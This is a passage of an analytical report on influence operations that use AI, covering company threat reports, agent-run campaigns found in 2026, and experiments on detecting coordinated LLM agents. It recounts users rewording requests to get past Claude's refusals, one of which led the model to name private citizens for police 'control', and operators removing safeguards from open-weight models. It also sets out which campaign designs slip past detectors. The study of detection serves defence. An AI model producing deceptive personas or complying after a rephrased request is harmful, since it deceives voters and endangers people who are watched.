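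After Claude recognised one of their dossiers as political defamation, the Malaysian platform's operators toned down the wording and continued building the same system. In a surveillance case from the same Anthropic report, Claude refused to write a weekly report for Chinese police, then produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control" after the user rephrased the request. OpenAI's June report also mentions a refusal to produce personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, but does not describe how the operators responded.

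These cases suggest that a refusal seldom ends an operation, but the sample is biased toward determined operators. Someone who gave up after being refused would leave one odd request in the logs and no campaign to write about. Nobody outside the companies can say how many people gave up this way.

### What the records leave out

AI companies decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, so its nine cases can't show how common influence operations are among its users. Neither company says how many suspicious accounts it investigated and cleared, or how many operations it found much later than it should have. None of the nine cases has a Western government as its known sponsor, which is also true of the foreign efforts in the Princeton data.

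A company can also have a stake in the subject of a campaign it reports. The first Chinese campaign in OpenAI's June report criticised the data centres that the AI industry depends on, and the second was connected to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI gave the activity the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale and said that most posts had little or no engagement. Its evidence may be sound, but the company might not have reported a campaign that small against another industry.

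Developers also depend on operators' own accounts of their success. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one official, but Anthropic could not verify them. Its report is not always consistent about what happened after drafting. The summary of trends mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but the case study of the Emirati operation says Anthropic could not confirm whether any testimony had reached its intended audience.

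Each developer sees only the work done on its own models. The Bangladeshi operator asked Claude to write at least 1,500 prompts for an image generator. Claude does not have one, so another company's product probably made the pictures. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* already noted that operators were increasingly using several models. Companies can fill some of these gaps by exchanging leads, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the Kenya case.

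Bans don't always end operations either. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts in rotation. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that a Russian operation the company had exposed in October 2024 was active again a year later, partly using other companies' tools to make videos.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because the developer gets no record of what an operator does with a privately run copy. The Chinese status reports described teams using locally installed models, mainly Chinese ones, for monitoring, translation and writing. According to one report, teams in the user's province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this. The content OpenAI found from the Takaichi campaign did not appear to come from its own models.

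Yet the same user used ChatGPT to polish the reports, and the operators in the June case used it to write posts and draw cartoons. OpenAI said it could not determine why they had chosen an American model. They may have preferred its English, or individual employees may have ignored their employer's policy, but neither company has published evidence for either explanation.

These cases don't show that most operators will eventually make the same slip. If nine out of ten Chinese teams worked only on local models and one also used ChatGPT, OpenAI would see only that one and would accurately report that Chinese operators still use its product. It would report the same thing if the proportions were reversed. Investigators can learn more about the teams OpenAI doesn't see only from evidence outside the AI companies, such as the posts the teams publish or the servers on which they run their models.

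## Campaigns run by AI agents that were found in 2026

When a campaign runs on a private copy of a model, someone outside the AI companies has to discover it. On 18 September 2026, the New York Times described several such campaigns.

### Iran, China and two Israeli firms

The Jerusalem Post's *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI* (2026) summarises the investigation. US officials told the Times that groups in China, Iran and Israel had downloaded and modified Chinese models to build agents. Hundreds of these agents opened thousands of accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. The officials called this one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

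The operators had also removed the models' built-in safeguards against creating fake profiles, according to Edelson's *Especially disturbing and dangerous* (2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site Ynet. No company could ban them the way Anthropic had banned users of Claude.

US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The officials and security researchers who described this work asked not to be named, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, İran ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla sosyal medyada etki kampanyaları yürüttüğü*. They did not explain what first exposed the groups, so the first signal is coded as "undisclosed".

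The officials' knowledge of the models suggests how investigators worked. A post on X does not normally show which model wrote it, and the developer of a downloaded model has no record of what it wrote. An agent might expose its model by accident, for example by posting an error message. But officials who know that a group modified a particular kind of model have probably seen one of the group's servers, read its messages or talked to someone involved. "Government investigation" is therefore the best code for the attribution. If this inference is right, the Iranian and Chinese cases are weak evidence that a platform could have found the same campaigns from the accounts alone.

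The officials who spoke to The Times called the campaigns crude. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that agents can be fairly sophisticated and can "look more like a human user". He expects more campaigns of this kind as the technology spreads. The officials were describing campaigns that investigators had caught, so their assessment is compatible with Crichton's view of what agents can do.

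### IntelEye's 10,000 accounts

The best-documented case is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group. In the months before Israel's general election of 27 October 2026, it used AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to run about 1,000 fake accounts. Some posts supported the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and others opposed him.

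Maor Sellek, a co-founder of IntelEye, told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 of the accounts and handed control of them to autonomous agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success. "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," he said. He described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and how to detect such misuse.

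The posts for and against Netanyahu fit this explanation, since a researcher testing whether agents can pass as people has no reason to care who wins. But they would also fit a company building up accounts to sell later, or one with clients on both sides. Sellek had an obvious reason to call the work research and to play down its effect. A written test plan or a warning to the platforms, dated before the Times started asking questions, would make his account much more convincing.

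If he is right, IntelEye was not running an influence operation in the sense used here, because it was not trying to sway anyone. But its agents still deceived the Israelis who argued with them about the election. A platform could not have told a test on real voters from a campaign aimed at them, since the two can produce identical comments.

IntelEye also doesn't fully meet the definition of an agent-run campaign, because people bought the accounts. Nine out of ten of those accounts did not work, but Sellek's figures don't show whether the platforms suspended them, the seller supplied bad accounts, or IntelEye never used them. Only suspensions would be good evidence that platforms catch most bought accounts.

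The first signal is again coded "undisclosed". The clearest evidence that IntelEye controlled the accounts is a statement by its co-founder, Sellek. The coding rule oddly classes this as "insider disclosure", the same code given to Savchuk's secret filming in St Petersburg, though she set out to expose her employer and he was defending his company. It is still unclear what IntelEye was trying to achieve.

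In a second case from the same election, the newspaper Haaretz reported on 22 October that dozens of bots created to undermine the Iranian government were now promoting Netanyahu's party, Likud, and attacking his rivals, according to an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post as *Bots, deepfakes and surveillance* (2026). The article does not identify the bots as AI agents. Accounts repurposed in this way keep their old posts unless someone deletes them, and those posts can point to a previous owner or client.

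### What Meta reported in August

Three weeks before the Times story, Meta wrote of AI agents that it had "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale". Its August 2026 report mostly covers older kinds of automation, and two of its cases show how far those had developed.

The first is an Israeli network that Meta believes worked for several clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. People set up pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts then commented on their posts so that the platform would show those posts to more people. The operators called this the "Mother-Child" tactic. They connected their software to a commercial AI service, which wrote comments to suit each post.

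The network's main accounts criticised candidates in France's municipal elections, supported or attacked parties in Togo and Gabon, and spread anti-government messages in Iran and Angola. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram accounts, though some of those followers may have been fake.

Meta gives only its standard phrase about a regional investigation, so the first signal is "undisclosed". The "child" accounts existed to comment on the same small set of "mother" accounts, which left a trace regardless of how well they wrote. Meta does not say whether this pattern led to their discovery. It must also have seen something the operators wrote, since it knows their name for the tactic.

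Another difference from IntelEye is the AI service, whose provider received a request for each batch of comments and could have noticed the operation from its own records. Meta doesn't name the service or say whether it contacted the provider.

Meta's Iranian case was much smaller and much less automated. It used four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities including Atlanta and San Diego, and ran meme accounts with anti-Republican messages and posts about immigration and the Israel-Palestine conflict. AI produced some of the content.

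The operators tagged real journalists and politicians and sent direct messages to news outlets and prominent political figures to propose collaborations. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none agreed (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026). The accounts still had about 79,400 followers on Instagram, and Meta judged their reach "moderate", which is more than most state-backed campaigns achieve. People ran the personas in this operation, while the Times's sources called the Iranian operation run by agents crude. These two cases don't suggest that automation had yet brought Iranian operators a larger audience, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

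Meta found this network through an internal investigation as well. Its operators connected only through proxy or hosting services in the United States and Canada, which hid their location. Meta still found links to people in Iran but did not describe those links. The code for the first signal is "undisclosed", and the best code for the attribution is "account forensics".

A third network, which Meta traced to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, left a clearer signal. One group of its accounts posted identical messages within a very short time of each other, which Meta took as a sign that a script was running them. Agents that write a different post for each account would not leave this signal.

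Meta's statement that it had not seen agents used extensively is hard to reconcile with the Times story, which named Facebook and Instagram among the platforms where agents had opened accounts. Timing may explain part of the discrepancy, because Meta's report mainly covers the first half of 2026. Meta may also have caught some of these accounts without knowing that agents ran them, since an agent and a script that fetches text from a language model can look much the same to a platform. Outsiders learned that IntelEye used agents from IntelEye itself.

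### The French trail to BlackCore

A French investigation may have found the Israeli network before Meta did. In March 2026 the French agency Viginum detected websites and social media accounts attacking the left-wing party La France Insoumise and its candidates in the municipal elections of 15 and 22 March. It called the operation "Rokh Solis". The sites falsely accused mayoral candidates in Marseille, Toulouse and Roubaix of crimes including sexual assault.

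In May, Reuters reported that French authorities suspected an Israeli firm called BlackCore. Its reporters could not find out who was behind BlackCore or where it was based, and found no trace of it in Israeli company records, according to their article in The Jerusalem Post. In June, Marc-Antoine Brillant, the head of Viginum, said that technical work had led his agency to BlackCore. Viginum also suspected the firm of meddling in elections in New York and Scotland and of operating in Angola and Togo, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes*.

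The French newspaper Libération and Haaretz also found the operation's digital tools on a server linked to BlackCore and two companies in Tel Aviv, according to Spill's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in US and Scottish elections, French watchdog says*. TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections* reports that the client is still unknown and that France asked Israel to help identify it. "Account forensics" is the best fit for both codes, although a government agency did much of the work.

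Meta does not name a firm in its Israeli case, but its list of targets closely matches Viginum's. All five places where Viginum suspected BlackCore of working are in countries on Meta's list, and Meta also mentions the French municipal elections and the New York mayoral race. Several Israeli contractors might be interested in France or New York, but far fewer would be working in both Togo and Angola. Meta and Viginum therefore probably found the same operation or parts of it, though neither has publicly confirmed this.

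If they did, a catalogue built from Meta's notices would name the wrong discoverer or leave out one of two. Meta's August notice mentions only the company's own investigation, although Viginum had detected the French campaign in March.

### The jobs that people kept

| Campaign | Jobs software did | Jobs people did | First signal | Evidence of who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian and Chinese groups | Opened accounts, wrote posts, coordinated messages | Set goals, modified the models, ran the machines | Undisclosed | Government investigation |
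| IntelEye | Ran about 1,000 accounts and wrote comments | Bought the accounts, built the agents, set the task | Undisclosed | Insider disclosure |
| Israeli network in Meta's report | Wrote and posted comments | Found clients, set up the main accounts, chose the topics | Undisclosed | Account forensics |
| Iranian network in Meta's report | Produced some of the content | Ran the personas, approached politicians and journalists | Undisclosed | Account forensics |

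Some of the entries under "jobs people did" are inferences. No official has described what the people behind the Iranian and Chinese campaigns did, but someone had to choose the targets and pay for the computers. There is no evidence in any of the four cases that software chose the campaign's goal.

The missing jobs are those of the commenters, who did most to expose the Internet Research Agency from inside. Planners and technicians remain.

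Some of the remaining work involves strangers. IntelEye needed a seller with thousands of accounts in stock. Such a stock may look like the set of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts described in Meta's report, which were mass-produced in Pakistan, probably so that they would be old enough to look genuine when someone used them. Like PeaceData's freelance writers, such a seller has payment records and a customer's contact details but may not know the customer's purpose.

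Investigators can also link campaigns through shared suppliers. Meta noticed that Doppelganger and a newer network run by ANO Dialog, the Russian organisation under EU sanctions, had outsourced work to the same contractor. In its chapter on scams, Meta argues that specialised suppliers make criminal networks more resilient but also easier to see, because each handover between suppliers can reveal something. The same should hold for influence operations that buy accounts, but not for those whose agents open their own, as the Times reported the Iranian and Chinese agents did.

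Automation may also remove payments that investigators could have followed, since advertisers have to give the platform a means of payment and commenting is free. The Israeli network spent only about $100 on advertising because its own accounts supplied the engagement. Two networks that Meta linked to Russians in the same report spent about $21,400 and $27,600.

### Why the known campaigns may be the clumsy ones

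The officials may be right that the known agent-run campaigns were crude, but the undiscovered ones may have been more careful. Suppose 20 such campaigns were running in 2026, ten crude and ten careful, and investigators found eight of the crude ones and one of the careful ones. Eight of the nine known campaigns would be crude, though only half of all campaigns were. If the careful campaigns had never existed, investigators would still have found eight crude ones, and the public record would look almost the same.

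The first agent-run campaigns might really be crude, for ordinary reasons. The method is new, and IntelEye could not get most of its accounts to work. Agents may also be better at producing posts than at winning readers. DiResta notes that it is still unclear whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion at all, even though they can produce more. A sponsor that sees no benefit may not bother to improve its campaigns.

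Secondary Infektion, a campaign run by people, operated for more than five years before anyone exposed it. A careful campaign run by AI agents that began in early 2026 and stayed hidden as long would not be discovered until 2031.

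## Experiments on whether coordinated AI agents can be detected

Researchers can study careful campaigns now by building their own, in a simulation or inside a copy of real data, and testing whether detectors find them. They know exactly which accounts are fake, which nobody knows about a real platform, so these tests avoid the selection effect that weakens every catalogue of known operations. But an invented campaign may be easier or harder to find than a real one.

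*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. The paper argues that agents with realistic faces, suitable slang and different posting rhythms can get past older detection software, and this is the claim that most needs testing. Investigators have often started from repetition, as Nimmo did when he searched for a misspelling of Salisbury. Detection software similarly looks for accounts whose activity is too alike to be independent.

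They think detection is still possible and want platforms to scan live traffic continuously for unusual coordination, though they expect operators to respond by making swarms resemble genuine grassroots movements. Their aim is to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be discovered. How well this can work depends on whether many accounts can push one message without becoming measurably alike.

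### How detectors measure similarity

Suppose the Belmark forum has 20,000 members, and each shared 20 of the 1,000 different links that circulated there in a month. Two members who chose at random would have 20 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4 links in common on average. The chance of having five or more in common is about one in 41,000, so a pair with five links in common looks suspicious.

But the forum has almost 200 million pairs of members, and about 4,800 of those pairs would share five or more links by luck, so one matching pair proves very little. A matching group is much better evidence. Eighty members form 3,160 pairs, and a randomly chosen group of that size would usually contain no matches, so luck would not explain all eighty fishermen matching each other.

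Two members may share many links without coordinating. Suppose each member takes ten of their 20 links from the month's 50 biggest stories and the other ten from the remaining 950. The chance that two members have five or more links in common then rises to about one in 37. A detector that ignored the popularity of the stories would flag more than five million innocent pairs.

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) applies the same reasoning to timing. When two accounts share the same post or link, the test measures how soon one follows the other. It then makes 100 random redraws of the sharing times and counts how often the random gaps are as short as the real ones. This gives p, the chance that two independent accounts would act so close together. One version of the test redraws the times from each account's daily routine. Another uses the times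 at which everyone shared that item, so that people reacting to the same breaking news don't appear coordinated.

They also worked out how much similarity a detector needs. Each pair gets a score of −ln p − 1, which averages zero for unrelated accounts. Let μ be the average score among k coordinated accounts in a population of n. For a fairly small group, a fast test should find the group when μ is above

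√n ÷ (k − 1),

and no test can find it reliably when μ is below

√(2 ln(n ÷ k) ÷ (k − 1)).

For 80 fake fishermen among 20,000 members, these limits are about 1.8 and 0.4. A fast test should find the fishermen if a typical pair has a p of 0.06 or less, and no test can do so reliably if the typical p is above 0.25. Unrelated pairs have a typical p of 0.37. A p of 0.06 would be weak evidence against any two accounts, but the 80 fishermen form 3,160 pairs, which together are enough to detect them. A large swarm may therefore be detectable even if its accounts vary their behaviour and resemble each other only faintly. Small groups are much harder to find. Ten fishermen would need an average score of almost 16 to be detected.

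The formulas are approximations for large populations, and real operations are messier. Iannucci and colleagues tested their method on 26 known operations. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. Their best version, which used data on who reposted the same posts, had a median score of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods. The comparison is not exact, and the new method had some advantage because it was given the number of accounts to look for.

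A more serious problem is that the software found an unusually tight-knit group in almost every dataset, whether or not that group was the operation, so finding one is not enough to identify a campaign. When the researchers pooled seven kinds of behaviour, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the flagged group belonged to the operation, depending on the version of the test.

The tests that treated almost any closeness in time as suspicious were best at recovering the known operations. Iannucci and colleagues think this may be an artefact of the data. The platforms may have caught mainly accounts that made no effort to imitate ordinary people's timing, or the honest accounts may be a poor sample. If the first explanation is right, even an F1 of 0.62 overstates how well the method would detect more careful accounts.

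### Traces that simulated agents left

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, observed coordination in a simulated social network of 50 agents, all running on the same language model. Ten were operatives who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

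The researchers gave the operatives different amounts of information. Some groups shared only a goal, some also knew who their teammates were, and some met every five rounds to review their results and agree on tactics. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran each version three times.

| Measure | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
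| Similarity of posts (1 = same meaning) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |

Agents that knew only who their teammates were coordinated almost as well as those that held meetings. Operatives that did not know each other still wrote posts far more alike than those of ordinary agents, a more useful result for investigators. Such traces can appear without anyone sending instructions. In their meetings, the agents proposed that everyone use the same key phrases, the kind of clue the Belmark moderator noticed.

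This is only weak evidence that real swarms would be easy to find. The operatives' task was to spread a hashtag, not to stay hidden, and Orlando and colleagues did not run a detector. The ordinary agents had no shared cause to promote, so the comparison can't show whether operatives stand out from honest supporters who repeat the same candidate's slogans. Because one model wrote for all ten operatives, some of the resemblance may also come from the model rather than the teamwork.

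*IO Factory*, which several of the swarm paper's authors helped to build, is far larger but addresses a different question. Each of its main experiments compared 13 pairs of runs, with 10,000 simulated civilians in every run. One run in each pair also included 1,000 AI operators, guided by a manager that never posted. Another run, meant to show that the system works at that size, had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators.

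The operators moved average opinion in the intended direction. Compared with the runs without them, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34. These figures don't show how persuasive a real campaign would be, because a language model rated how persuasive each post was and a formula chosen by the researchers determined how far it moved each civilian's opinion. The program also recorded a "coordinated posting score", which was 1.000 in every run with operators in the main experiments. But the researchers did not test whether someone without their records could have told the operators from the civilians.

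### Detectors against AI-written campaigns

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran detectors on Telegram data. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels had published between March and August 2025, when wars in Gaza and Iran dominated many of the channels. They then added groups of five, ten or 20 fake channels to two-week stretches of this data, without posting anything on Telegram.

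A language model wrote everything the fake channels published. Each channel posted ten ordinary items a day in a style borrowed from a real channel, and also pushed the campaign's claim either one or four times a day. The claims concerned invented organisations or vague rumours. The researchers designed 20 versions of the campaign and generated each one three times.

Each detector's score is the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

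| What the detector looks for | Score on campaigns that suit it | Score on other campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| The same link | Perfect (posts with a common link) | No better than guessing (posts without one) |
| Simultaneous posting | 0.95–0.97 (posts within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over hours) |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 (reworded claims about a named organisation) | 0.63–0.81 (few channels, busy news periods or vague claims) |
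| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one campaign post a day) |

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues are therefore right that older detectors, which look for copied text or simultaneous posts, miss campaigns that do neither. Some real campaigns still copy text or post simultaneously. The 70 news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

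But rewording did not defeat the detector that compared meaning. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents what the post is about, and it treats English and Russian alike. It found every campaign that pushed its claim four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian, because the channels kept making the same point even though their posts shared no phrases.

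Campaigns that pushed a vague claim only once a day were much harder to detect. A score of 0.87 or 0.94 means only that the detector ranked the fake channels above most real ones. The real channels that most resembled each other still ranked highest, so the ten most suspicious channels included at most one fake channel, and often none.

When the detector caught 80% of the fake channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real ones if the campaign posted four times a day, but 16.6% in the hardest low-activity campaign. With 195 real channels and ten fake ones, the higher rate means about 32 false alarms for eight correct ones. If the rates stayed the same on a platform with 20,000 real channels and ten fake ones, the detector would raise up to 60 false alarms in the easier case and about 3,300 in the harder one.

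The false alarms were also more common for some groups than others. In the hardest campaign, the detector flagged 30% of the channels that offered alternative views on geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. The pattern depends on the detector. During the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, software that compared wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels, though there were only eight, so the percentages are rough. Channels that relay the same news agencies naturally resemble each other, and a platform that relied on such a detector could remove one side's honest supporters.

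Antonakaki and Ioannidis mention several ways their campaigns differ from real ones. The fake channels were new, while real operators often use old accounts and may build credibility for months or adapt once a platform starts looking for them. Some of the cover posts may also have been less varied than a real operator's, because most of the headlines that inspired them came from Russian state outlets.

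### When the ordinary users are also AI

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then moved the campaigns into a simulation in which 100 agents imitated real Telegram channels, while another 20 official channels and state media outlets repeated their real posts. The agents wrote more about the war with Iran when it began, although no instruction mentioned it, and their daily output on the subject followed the real pattern more closely than a purely statistical model did (a correlation of 0.86, against 0.64). But they reacted too weakly. On the first day of the war, the agents published 2.2 times their usual number of posts on the conflict, compared with 10.6 times for the real channels.

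No detector worked in this simulation. The one that compared meaning scored between 0.57 and 0.61, barely better than guessing. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it also had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 channels outside the campaign.

The campaign was harder to detect partly because the fake channels published more ordinary posts, which diluted it. A bigger reason was that the ordinary agents were already too alike. They all used one language model and reacted to the same news, and a typical agent's similarity to other channels was about 40 times a real channel's. The campaign therefore no longer stood out from its surroundings, which detection depends on.

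This is mainly a warning to researchers who test detectors in simulations, but it could also matter on real platforms. If more honest people let AI write or polish their posts, those posts may become more alike, and campaigns would be harder to pick out. The experiment exaggerates the problem because real users would use different models and start from their own opinions.

When the campaign's posts appeared in the ordinary agents' feeds, 10 to 15 ordinary channels in each run began to repeat its claims in their own words. The detector then wrongly flagged several of these channels. An observer who looked only at content could not have told the campaign's members from the channels it had convinced. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that detectors would need other evidence, such as an account's history and who influenced whom.

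### Judging accounts one at a time

Other detectors examine one account at a time and estimate whether a machine runs it. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's profile details, the order in which it posts, replies and reposts, and an estimate of how likely AI is to have written its tweets. It correctly classified 98.46% of a set of AI-driven accounts from Twitter and 97.5% of a set from a simulation called BotSim.

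These figures look much better than those for coordination, but few accounts on a real forum are fake. If the software were right 98.46% of the time about both honest and fake members, it would flag 79 of the 80 fake fishermen in Belmark and about 308 of the 20,000 honest members, so about four out of five accusations would be wrong.

The accuracy may not carry over to a real platform either. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard tests often overstate detectors' performance because they choose accounts at random. It recommends comparing bots with honest people who post just as often, and testing detectors on later events and other platforms. According to *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), detectors that examine the connections between accounts were right only 72.7% of the time on BotSim's accounts.

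People may notice things that software misses. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. Its 80 bots had learned by trial and error to gain influence without being suspended, though they were not language-model agents like those in the other experiments. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part, and each day they listed the accounts they suspected.

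The participants' F1 scores were mediocre, at 0.45 for men and 0.44 for women. People aged 35 or over scored 0.57 and younger people scored 0.34. Native English speakers did much better than others, perhaps because they knew more about the American policies the campaigns concerned. Combining people's reports with software worked better than using either alone.

The conditions were also unusually favourable for detection. More than a quarter of the accounts were bots, and participants could earn a bonus for accurate reports. The Belmark moderator, who has to find 80 fake accounts among 20,000 members without expecting any, would probably do worse. Her one advantage over a panel of strangers is that she knows how people in Belmark talk about cod.

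### Questioning the agents

An agent that revealed what it was doing would be the closest thing to an insider in an automated campaign. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) tests Bot-Mod, a system that tries to uncover the hidden aims of agents on a social network of AI agents. Bot-Mod found about two-thirds of the malicious agents, while the best content-only method found about half.

Bot-Mod also raised more false alarms than some of the other methods, so a fair comparison has to hold the false-alarm rate constant. With 5.5% of the harmless agents flagged, Bot-Mod found 60% of the malicious ones, while a language model that judged content without any training examples found 50%. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, with 9.2% of the harmless agents flagged, Bot-Mod found 66% and the language model found 54%.

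Questioning therefore helps, but it isn't yet a dependable way to discover a campaign. Even with the same error rates, questioning the members of a forum with 80 fake and 20,000 honest accounts would produce about 48 correct accusations and 1,100 false ones. Belmark's honest members would also have to tolerate the questions, and many would ignore them. Questioning is easier to try on a network of agents because they can't take offence.

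An agent could also refuse the work or report it without being asked. The simulations offer little sign of this, though none was designed to measure it. In all three, the agents were models that anyone can download. In one simulation they secretly worked together for a politician, and in another they tried to lower trust in public institutions. An agent might behave differently if it believed the voters were real. But when hosted models refused requests in the cases Anthropic and OpenAI published, users often reworded the request or went ahead without the model. The operators of the Iranian and Chinese campaigns found in 2026 had already removed some of their models' safeguards.

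Agents sometimes state plainly that they are coordinating. One of the operatives that Orlando and colleagues simulated wanted to re-share a post because "it strongly supports my teammate's message and aligns with our shared campaign objectives". But the agent wrote this in the simulation's logs, which the researchers controlled. In a real campaign run on a private copy of a model, a note like this would be on the operator's own computer.
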